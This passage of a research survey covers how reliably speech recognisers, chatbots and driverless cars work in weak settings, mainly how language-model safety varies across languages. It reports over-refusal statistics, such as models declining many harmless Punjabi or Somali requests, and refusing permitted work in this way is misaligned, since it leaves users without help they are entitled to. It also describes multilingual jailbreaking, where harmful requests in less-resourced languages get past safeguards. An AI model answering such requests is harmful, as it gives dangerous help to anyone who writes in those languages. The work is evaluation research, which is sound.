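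None of these signals proves that a recogniser is at fault. People may repeat themselves because of traffic noise, or stop using voice because they have moved into a shared office. A repeat rate of 15% means little on its own, but if it is 15% in one district and 5% in the others, the deployer knows where to use human transcribers. Their transcripts can show whether the system is getting words wrong.

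Automatic checks can catch the crudest failures. A transcript that repeats a phrase ten times or contains more words than anyone could say in the length of the clip is almost certainly wrong. Such a check would have flagged many of Whisper's errors on Indian accents, but it would have missed "go and see what happens", because only someone who listens to the recording can catch fluent text that the speaker never said.

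The company with evidence of recognition errors often cannot fix the recogniser. A bank that buys speech recognition can see a customer repeat a request and then start typing, but its supplier may see only two unrelated clips. The bank would have to tell the supplier about this behaviour, and customers would have to agree to share their recordings. The bank, in turn, depends on the supplier to publish results for each accent whenever it updates the model.

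Accent tests need varied speakers too. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) is a welcome addition to the standard tests, but 31 of its 57 speakers work in engineering or technology, and 43 belong to the Brahmin or Chhetri groups. A good score on it would be weak evidence that a system can recognize the speech of a Nepali farmer phoning a bank.

Finally, a deployer can ask users, including former users. Three-quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to provide recordings to improve the technology. One of them, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" when it failed, also expected to be paid for the work.

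## Are language models still less safe in less-resourced languages?

A chatbot that gives dangerous answers in one language can harm people anywhere, because anyone who wants such an answer can ask in that language, whereas a speech recogniser that works badly in one language mostly harms the people who speak it. Withdrawing the chatbot from one country would therefore do little good. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is still serious. If it is, the deployer has to fix it or restrict the language everywhere. If it has largely gone away, safety is a poor reason to delay release to speakers of smaller languages.

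Language models were certainly less safe in less-resourced languages in 2023. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that, in a test by Yong, Menghini and Bach, harmful requests got past a model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in less-resourced languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues' review of 50 papers, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the rate in well-resourced languages below 15%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues reported that requests in less-resourced languages were about three times as likely to draw out harmful content. Much of the later debate has relied on their test, MultiJail, which contains 315 requests in each of ten languages.

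### Small gaps in most leading models

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a study mainly of Korean and English, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses. The unsafe response rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three least-resourced languages, and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table shows the gap for each model. (A label such as "8B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

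| Model | Unsafe response rate in less-resourced languages minus rate in well-resourced ones, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

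The overall gap of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from the first three models. The other ten have an average gap of about −0.2 points, so they are, if anything, very slightly safer in the less-resourced languages. According to the paper's text, all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within 1 point, but the gap for Gemini 3 Pro in the paper's list is 2.8 points.

Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap, meaning that if the two groups of languages were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a gap of 2.3 points over some 57,000 responses would be highly significant if every response counted as a separate observation, so the calculation presumably used fewer, larger units, such as requests. The results for individual models are better evidence than this p-value that the gap has mostly closed.

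Some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail requests. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how randomly it chooses words, and collected ten responses to each request, 1.9 million in total. English had the highest unsafe response rate in 22 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's models and two of Anthropic's Claude.

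Those 22 configurations come from only a few models, since most models appear several times at different settings. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On XSafety, a different set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. Which models are least safe in English therefore depends partly on the test.

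Grok averaged an unsafe response rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of responses, too few to explain the difference. A deployer that looked only at the gap between languages would miss that even Grok's Bengali rate is higher than the overall rate of any configuration from the other four companies, which ranged from 2.3% to 11.8%.

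### Separating the model, the language and the request

An unsafe response rate doesn't show why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and the requests are the questions. Their formula for the probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is:

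P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

- θⱼ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δⱼL is how much safer the model is in this language than in English. It is negative if the model is less safe.
- βᵢ is how difficult the request is to handle safely in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, perhaps because of a bad translation.
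- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 means a 50% chance of a safe response, and higher results mean a higher chance. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose α = 1, θ = 2 and β = −1. In English the result is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the chance of an unsafe response is about 5%. Now suppose the model is a little weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.5) and Swahili is a little harder for all models (γ = 0.3). The result falls to 2.2 and the chance of an unsafe response doubles to 10%. If this request is also unusually hard in Swahili (τ = 1.2), the result falls to 1 and the chance rises to 27%. More safety training in Swahili might fix the model's weakness in the language, but if the request is unusually hard because it was mistranslated, the test needs fixing instead of the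 model.

The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, because a language that makes every request harder looks much like one in which many requests happen to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that gave similar results in every language and held τ close to zero for them. The remaining estimates depend somewhat on that choice.

After adjusting for each language's overall effect, 44% of the other requests were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest values of τ were more common for requests about physical crimes, such as theft, than for those about abstract harms, such as discrimination. An average for Javanese could therefore hide weaker safety on particular topics.

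Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it mattered for some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 106 of 945 translations. An automated check rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe, even though it is only unhelpful.

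The formula also predicted well whether responses would be safe in a language that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it gave the safe one a higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the formula had no information about that language, this suggests that the model and the request usually matter more than the language does.

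### Evidence that the gap persists

Other studies report much larger gaps. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers.

The test had only 14 requests per language, so each one changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. If the model refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from 16% to 61%. That whole range is below the English figure, but the comparison has two more serious flaws. The English requests were worded differently from the others, and the program that counted refusals searched for English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer.

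*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) avoided both problems by using the same 100 requests in English and Somali and checking a sample of the automatic labels by hand. It tested four small models that run on a personal computer. Somali has 15–20 million native speakers.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
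| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% |

Every model refused far less often in Somali, but harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30 across all 400 requests. Most of the replies that replaced refusals were gibberish, in the wrong language or off topic. Only nine of the 30 harmful answers were in coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma.

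Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32%, while each of the other three did so for at most 2%. Those three were therefore nearly useless in Somali, whether the request was harmful or harmless. Gemma refused harmful requests most often, but it was also the only model fluent enough in Somali to answer them coherently. If a model's fluency in a language improves faster than its training to refuse, it could temporarily become more dangerous in that language.

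*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten African languages, in both open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies run themselves. Models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were too poor to be useful. This accidental safety may disappear as models improve in these languages.

In South Asian languages, safety varies widely between models. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 languages and classed 18.7% of the responses as unsafe. The rate was 1% for xAI's Grok-3, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5% for Llama 4, but 46% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Qwen 1.5, two small models from earlier generations. These rates cover all responses, including those to the 125 harmless prompts, so they aren't comparable with MultiJail's. They also don't show how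 much safer the models are in English.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that only 12.8% of prompts led to responses with the same safety label in all twelve languages. This is less alarming than it sounds, because agreement across so many languages is hard to achieve. If a model's response had an 85% chance of getting its usual label in each language, independently of the others, all twelve labels would match only 14% of the time.

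In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of small models as they read harmful and harmless requests in English. The difference between the average activity for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones gives a direction in the model's internal space that earlier work has linked to refusal. The researchers then calculated the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English signal it contained. For example, if the English difference is 10 units long and the Hausa difference extends 0.5 units in the same direction, the model keeps 5% of the English signal in Hausa.

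Every combination of language and model kept less than 10%, except Swahili in Llama, which kept about 27%. The models had only about a 1% chance of beginning their reply with a standard refusal. These results help explain how safety training in English can fail to carry over to other languages. They are weaker evidence about harm, because a model that replies with gibberish would also score badly on both measures.

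### Why the results conflict

Model size explains much of the disagreement. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 12 European languages. The 8B model had an unsafe response rate of 2.0% in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and 18.5% in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. For the 70B model, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%, so the gap was 2.8 points instead of 16.5. The 70B model had helped to build the test, which may have slightly improved its results, but the 8B model's gap is close to the 17.4 points that Lee and colleagues found with quite different languages.

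Age probably matters too, though it is hard to separate from size. Lee and colleagues date their 13 models to 2025 and 2026, but one of them, Llama 3.1, is from 2024. Most of the small models in the other studies are also from 2024 or earlier. However, Mistral Large 3, which is both recent and large (675 billion parameters), still had a gap of 8.8 points.

The choice of languages matters even for a single model. On MultiJail, Gemma 2's unsafe response rate was only 0.7 points higher in less-resourced languages, but Dahir found a 10-point difference between Somali and English. Dahir used different requests and a compressed version of Gemma, and the compression may have made the model worse. Still, good results in languages as large as Bengali and Swahili are weak evidence that a model is safe in Somali, and even weaker evidence that it is safe in Igala.

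Whether a model is open or closed also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues gave 14 models plainly worded harmful requests in English and Korean. On average, the share of requests answered was 4.5 points lower in Korean than in English for the five closed models, but 6.0 points higher for five open models from outside Korea. Closed models are often larger, and companies may train them more heavily to refuse, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

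Finally, some studies count refusals and others count harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B in Somali, the refusal rate fell by 93 points while the rate of harmful answers rose by 12 points. The model mostly produces nonsense in Somali, so the drop in refusals alone would greatly overstate how often it helps people do harm. Grading can also go wrong, since automated judges are less reliable in some languages than in others.

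The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. In languages such as Bengali and Swahili, most leading models are now about as safe as in English. Small open models still have large safety gaps between languages. For the least-resourced languages, there is little evidence about leading models, and companies have released stronger models since these tests. MultiJail has also been public for years, so developers may have trained on it. To test the least-resourced languages, researchers could give the latest models several hundred new requests, using the same requests in English and in languages such as Igala and Somali, and have native speakers grade the responses.

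A deployer shouldn't assume that all its products are as safe as its best model. If it offers a large model on its website and a small one in a phone app, the website might be safe in Latvian while the app is not.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the opposite fault, also varies by language. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, the worst result Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report. In Dahir's test, Aya 23 did worse in Somali than if it had refused at random, refusing 34% of harmless requests but only 5% of harmful ones.

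Stronger models have a milder version of this problem. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, and found that refusals of the harmless ones could be roughly twice as common in Korean as in English. This accounts for only some of the apparent safety of models in Korean. When the researchers looked only at substantive answers to harmful requests, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

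Using a locally developed model doesn't necessarily help. Solar Open, from the Korean company Upstage, had one of the lower harm scores but refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model. The other three Korean models rarely refused harmless requests but gave more harmful answers than most models.

Small changes in over-refusal affect many people because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a new version of a model cuts the unsafe response rate from 10% to 5% while raising over-refusal from 4% to 8%. In every 20,000 requests, the new version gives one fewer harmful answer and refuses about 800 more harmless questions. That may be a good trade if the harmful answer would have helped someone build a weapon, but a bad one if it would have been a rude joke. The company could limit the extra refusals by making the model stricter only on the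 most dangerous subjects.

Over-refusal resembles an unannounced geofence. A Punjabi speaker can use the app but gets much less from it than an English speaker does, even though the deployer's map would still show the region as served.

### Training models to refuse in more languages

The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse in more languages, and Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how well this works. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost most of their tendency to refuse and gave harmful answers to about 60–70% of requests. They then trained the models to favour refusals, using harmful requests that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows the unsafe response rate after training on different sets of languages.

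| Languages in training | Pairs | 8B, well-resourced | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, well-resourced | 70B, less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six well-resourced | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

After training in English alone, the 70B model gave unsafe responses 9.1% of the time in the less-resourced languages. Training in all 12 languages cut that to 0.8%. Some of the improvement may come from having more examples, since the 12-language set was 12 times the size of the English one. But training in six well-resourced languages, with six times as many examples as the English set, still left a rate of 5.2%, so examples in the less-resourced languages seem to matter.

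The 8B model showed the opposite result. It was safer in less-resourced languages after training only in English than after training in all 12 languages. But with English-only training it often replied in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a similar problem. Its unsafe response rate was below 2%, but it nearly always refused with the same short sentence in English. Such a refusal withholds harmful information, but it is a poor reply to a Slovenian speaker who has written about suicide and needs to know where to find help.

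Training in more languages had little effect on the models' scores in a test of general knowledge, so improving safety doesn't have to make a model less capable. But every pair in the training set rewarded a refusal, so a deployer that used the set would need to check that the model hadn't also started refusing harmless questions.

Another approach is to add a guard model, a separate program that screens requests before the chatbot answers. Existing guard models often do this poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of those they tested scored 53.1% or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, where random guessing would score about 50%. After training on the new African data, small guard models performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size. A deployer can add such a guard without retraining the chatbot, so it is a practical alternative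 to blocking a language.

The quality of training data can matter more than its quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another case, researchers trained open models to imitate a stronger model's refusals, and the unsafe response rate rose by up to 16.6 points because some refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples reduced the damage.

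Teaching a model a new language can weaken its safety training, even if all the new text is harmless, according to research by Upadhayay and Behzadan that Lemofouet and colleagues review. This complicates the case for letting outsiders improve open models. A group that teaches an open model Somali should then retest the model's refusals in both English and Somali.

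## Can reliability in a weak setting be measured before release?

Retesting a model that has just learned Somali helps only if the test can show whether it is safe in Somali. Geofencing and staged rollout both depend on tests like this. For driverless cars, the main difficulty is collecting enough trials in the conditions where their reliability is in doubt. A language model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon, but somebody has to decide which are failures, and that is often hardest in the languages where models are weakest.

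### How much driving is enough?

A system that has never failed may have had few chances to fail. By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the rate is probably below 1%.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that we can't rule out is the one that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

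(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 5%.

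Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one serious failure per million kilometres in snow. If we treat each kilometre as a trial, the cars must drive 3 million kilometres in snow without a failure. If 2% of their driving is in snow, they must drive 150 million kilometres in all. Any failure along the way increases the distance required.

| Failures in snow | Snowy kilometres needed | All kilometres, if 2% are in snow |
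|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 150 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 240 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 310 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 530 million |

Reliability in narrower settings takes even longer to measure. If 5% of snowy kilometres have black ice, showing the same failure rate on black ice alone takes 60 million snowy kilometres of driving.

A company can shorten the wait by sending its cars to places where it snows. A hundred cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would cover 3 million kilometres in 100 snowy days. A cold city might take two or three winters to have that many snowy days, or longer if one of those winters is as dry as Denver's last one.

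However, the rule requires independent trials, and 10,000 kilometres driven in one storm are not independent, because the cars meet much the same temperature, light and ploughing throughout. After a software update, failure-free kilometres driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) considered driving in all conditions. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

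Fleets have grown a lot since then. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless fleet does better takes about 300 million miles without a death. A large company can now cover that distance, but mostly by carrying passengers, so the evidence comes after release. There is much less evidence for driving in snow. California requires 50,000 test miles before a first deployment permit. Even if all of those miles were driven in snow without a failure, they would show only that failures are rarer than one in about 17,000 miles.

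Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. About 3,000 miles without a taxi getting stuck in snow is enough for the company to conclude that this happens less than once every 1,000 miles. A test before release can therefore show that a car copes with ordinary snow, but not that it will hardly ever kill anyone there.

### Closed tracks and simulation

On a closed track, a company can create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one to occur on the road. Suppose a car driving in snow meets a patch of black ice every 1,000 kilometres, and the company wants fewer than one crash on such patches per million kilometres. That means the car can crash on fewer than one patch in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3,000 crash-free runs over an icy patch, instead of 3 million kilometres of driving in snow without such a crash.

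This works only if the ice on the track resembles the ice on the road and the company has correctly estimated how often its cars meet such patches. The runs also provide no evidence about hazards that nobody thought to build.

A simulator can replay a recorded scene thousands of times, with heavier snow or with a pedestrian stepping out. This is especially useful after a software update, because the company can check that the new version still handles every scene the old one did. But simulated kilometres count towards the rule of three only if a car that would crash on a real road also crashes in the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents how falling snow scatters a laser beam, a billion crash-free kilometres won't reveal a failure caused by that scattering. The company therefore still needs some driving on real snowy roads to check the simulator's predictions.

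Tracks and simulators therefore greatly reduce the distance a car must be driven to measure its reliability, but evaluators must then establish whether the test predicts reliability on the road. Kalra and Paddock called for new testing methods and adaptable regulations.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

Sample size is a smaller obstacle for language models. If a model answered all 315 of MultiJail's requests safely in Bengali, its unsafe response rate on requests of that kind would be below about 1%. (Ten answers to the same request would not count as ten independent trials.)

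Deciding which answers are safe is harder. Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to label the answers because it is cheaper and faster than people. But the judge may be weak in the same languages as the model it grades.

This can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu, an Indian language. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Telugu, and it wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers in both. The reported rate is then 10.8% in English and 6.8% in Telugu. If the researchers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the result:

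true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For Telugu, this gives (6.8 − 2) / (50 − 2) = 10%. But to find the catch rate, the researchers need Telugu speakers to grade a sample of answers, including some that the judge passed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in ten languages that compared a model's grading with that of human annotators. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.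 A third model graded the answers, and then the human annotators graded them.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and the annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These errors are large compared with the differences the test was meant to find. Every language came within about 10–15% of English on the share of acceptable answers, so a judge that is wrong on 15% or more of answers could hide or create such a gap. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their safety results.

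The judge and the annotator disagreed most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what kind of hair the test needs. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator rejected it.

The ranking doesn't simply follow how much text each language has online, since the judge did worse in Japanese and French than in Kiswahili. Some of the differences may come from the annotators, because each institute graded its own languages, usually with few annotators. A strict team in Japan, for example, could have raised the Japanese figure. The tests also differed, as the Cantonese one left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

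In a follow-up, the same network tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large judge's disagreement with human annotators ranged from 15% to 36% across languages. The range was 23% to 41% for a small judge that officially supports only English. Grading an agent is harder because the judge has to follow a series of actions. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges wrongly labelled the request harmless.

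Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the earlier test, so a judge that does well on chat answers in a language needs another check before it grades agents. The exact figures are uncertain because each language had only 156 tasks, each run once. The judges were mostly more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

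Lee and colleagues measured the effect of language more directly, because they had judges grade answers to the same requests in English and in Korean translation. They reported agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement.

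| Judge | Kappa in English | Kappa in translated Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Kanana 2 (a Korean model) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 14 judges | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Thirteen of the 14 judges agreed with people less in Korean than in English. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge in English, but its agreement fell the most, and six others did slightly better than it in Korean. A team that chose a judge from English results alone could easily pick the wrong one for Korean. Lee and colleagues warn that each figure rests on about 97 tasks, so the exact ranking is unreliable. The general fall is more convincing, although all 14 judges graded the same answers, so a few awkward answers could have affected every judge's result.

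Korean also has far more text online than Hausa or Igala, so these results may understate the problem in less-resourced languages. A study with an imperfect judge can still be useful. Lee and colleagues' main result was that models gave less harmful answers in Korean, and human grading of a sample agreed on the direction for all five models they checked.

Many researchers use model judges without checking them against human judgments in the language being tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in less-resourced ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human labels or expert opinion in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and compared it with people only in English. Eight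 of the papers included no human check. The review covers papers published up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since.

### What one more language adds

A count of languages does not show how much testing each one received. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets that developers can use to train or test models for safety.

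One dataset shows how using the same method for two languages can produce a worse test in one of them. Its makers machine-translated the same kinds of material into Hausa and Swahili, and had one native speaker of each language check 20 samples. They set a minimum translation-quality score of 70, but released the Hausa policy documents even though they scored 66.4. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3, as did the Hausa conversations, so the problem was confined to the more formal Hausa text. A developer who used this dataset could truthfully list both languages as covered without disclosing that some of the Hausa material fell below the minimum.

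The audit found other weaknesses that a list of languages would not reveal:

- Human annotators' agreement with each other was available for only six of the 25 language portions. The lowest kappa was 0.13, in Swahili, which is barely better than chance.
- Hausa had no data on self-harm, not even in translation.
- Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so a model that does well on all four hasn't passed four independent tests.
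- One paper described 986 Hausa prompts, but its public release contained 300.

The French portion had gaps too, including a lack of misinformation data originally written in French. Only one person rated how severe the gaps were in each language portion, so those ratings are partly a matter of opinion. The findings listed here are easier to verify, because anyone can count the prompts in a release.

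Single-message tests can also miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Nearly all the Hausa and Swahili data consists of single messages, but people have conversations with chatbots. Onuoha and colleagues cite Marx and Dunaiski (2026), who found that recent models mostly resisted single harmful requests in less-resourced African languages but gave harmful responses in 42–71% of longer conversations.

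Safety testers could build better tests by drawing on existing work in less-resourced languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 sets of tests. Nine of the ten that measured general ability focused on less-resourced languages, compared with seven of the 27 that measured safety. Researchers have therefore already found speakers and collected material in many of these languages.

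Who controls the test also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that in the first Singapore-led test, Kenya graded and analyzed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures. Kenya had more influence on the follow-up, to which it contributed ten new fraud tasks. The prompts from the first test are public and both models are open, so a Kenyan team with enough computing power could repeat that test, which it could not do with a company's private test.

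### What companies have agreed to

In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies recognised the need to strengthen models' abilities in many languages and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. This is welcome, but much weaker than a promise to publish test results for a language such as Hausa by a given date.

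The Forum's own brief, published in July 2026, has more detail. It concerns tests of whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and full coverage is impossible, so the Forum suggests that developers may need three tiers:

1. Full testing for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources.
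2. Basic testing for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety standard for less-resourced languages, along with some research funding.

The tiers are a sensible way to spend limited money, but the brief doesn't assign languages to them or define the minimum standard. Attackers can choose any language and have good reason to pick one from the bottom tier, so the Forum recommends broader coverage for jailbreak tests than for tests of ordinary use.

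Even a modest minimum of testing would be useful. Suppose a developer had one speaker of each of 200 languages grade 100 answers, at two minutes per answer. Each speaker would work for less than three and a half hours, and the total would be about 670 hours. Many developers could afford that. Finding qualified graders would be harder, especially for weapons tests, where they need to know both the language and the science.

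The Forum also recommends checking judges in each language and testing the model separately from the finished product. A chatbot may be safe in Hausa only because a filter blocks the model's bad answers, and another company using the same model without the filter would not have that protection.

Developers usually report their tests in a system card or model card published with the model. Onuoha and colleagues describe a typical claim, that the developer has evaluated the model "across N languages". Some cards, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1 and Muse Glimmer, are more specific about which languages the model supports.

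A supported language is not necessarily one in which the developer has tested safety thoroughly. As well as separate results for each language, the Forum wants developers to break results down by type of harm and testing method, and to report how often graders disagreed. An entry for Hausa might give these details:

- The developer tested 400 different requests, half of them written by Hausa speakers.
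- The released version of the model gave six unsafe answers, a rate of 1.5%. The true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.
- Two Hausa speakers graded 150 of the answers and agreed with the judge on 92% of them.

These numbers are invented, but an entry like this would take only a few lines, and readers could compare it with the English one.

### Which claims deserve trust

How much a claim about languages is worth depends mainly on what the developer publishes with it.

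| What the developer reports | What a Hausa speaker can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Tested in 14 languages", with one average score | Almost nothing about Hausa |
| A Hausa score from a judge checked only in English | A rough indication, which could be wrong in either direction |
| A Hausa score on translated requests, with Hausa speakers checking a sample | Good evidence about the kinds of request in the test, but possibly not about local forms of harm |
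| The same, with many requests written by Hausa speakers and some long conversations | Good evidence about ordinary use, including common failures |
| The same, repeated by an outside group on the released version | The best evidence available before release |

A developer that reports eight languages in the detail of the fourth row has therefore shown more than one that averages results over tests machine-translated into a hundred languages. None of these reports would rule out a very rare failure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a developer would need 300,000 answers to different requests, none of them dangerous, and a judge that misses almost no dangerous answers.

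Showing that a system is unreliable takes much less evidence than showing that it is reliable. If cars crash five times in 10,000 snowy kilometres, that is enough to conclude that they fail more than once per million kilometres, without driving another 3 million. If a Hausa speaker confirms that 20 of 100 answers were harmful, the developer knows that the model is not ready. A deployer can often justify closing a setting after a few days of testing, even where showing that it is safe to open would take years.

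## Do limits hold once the system is running?

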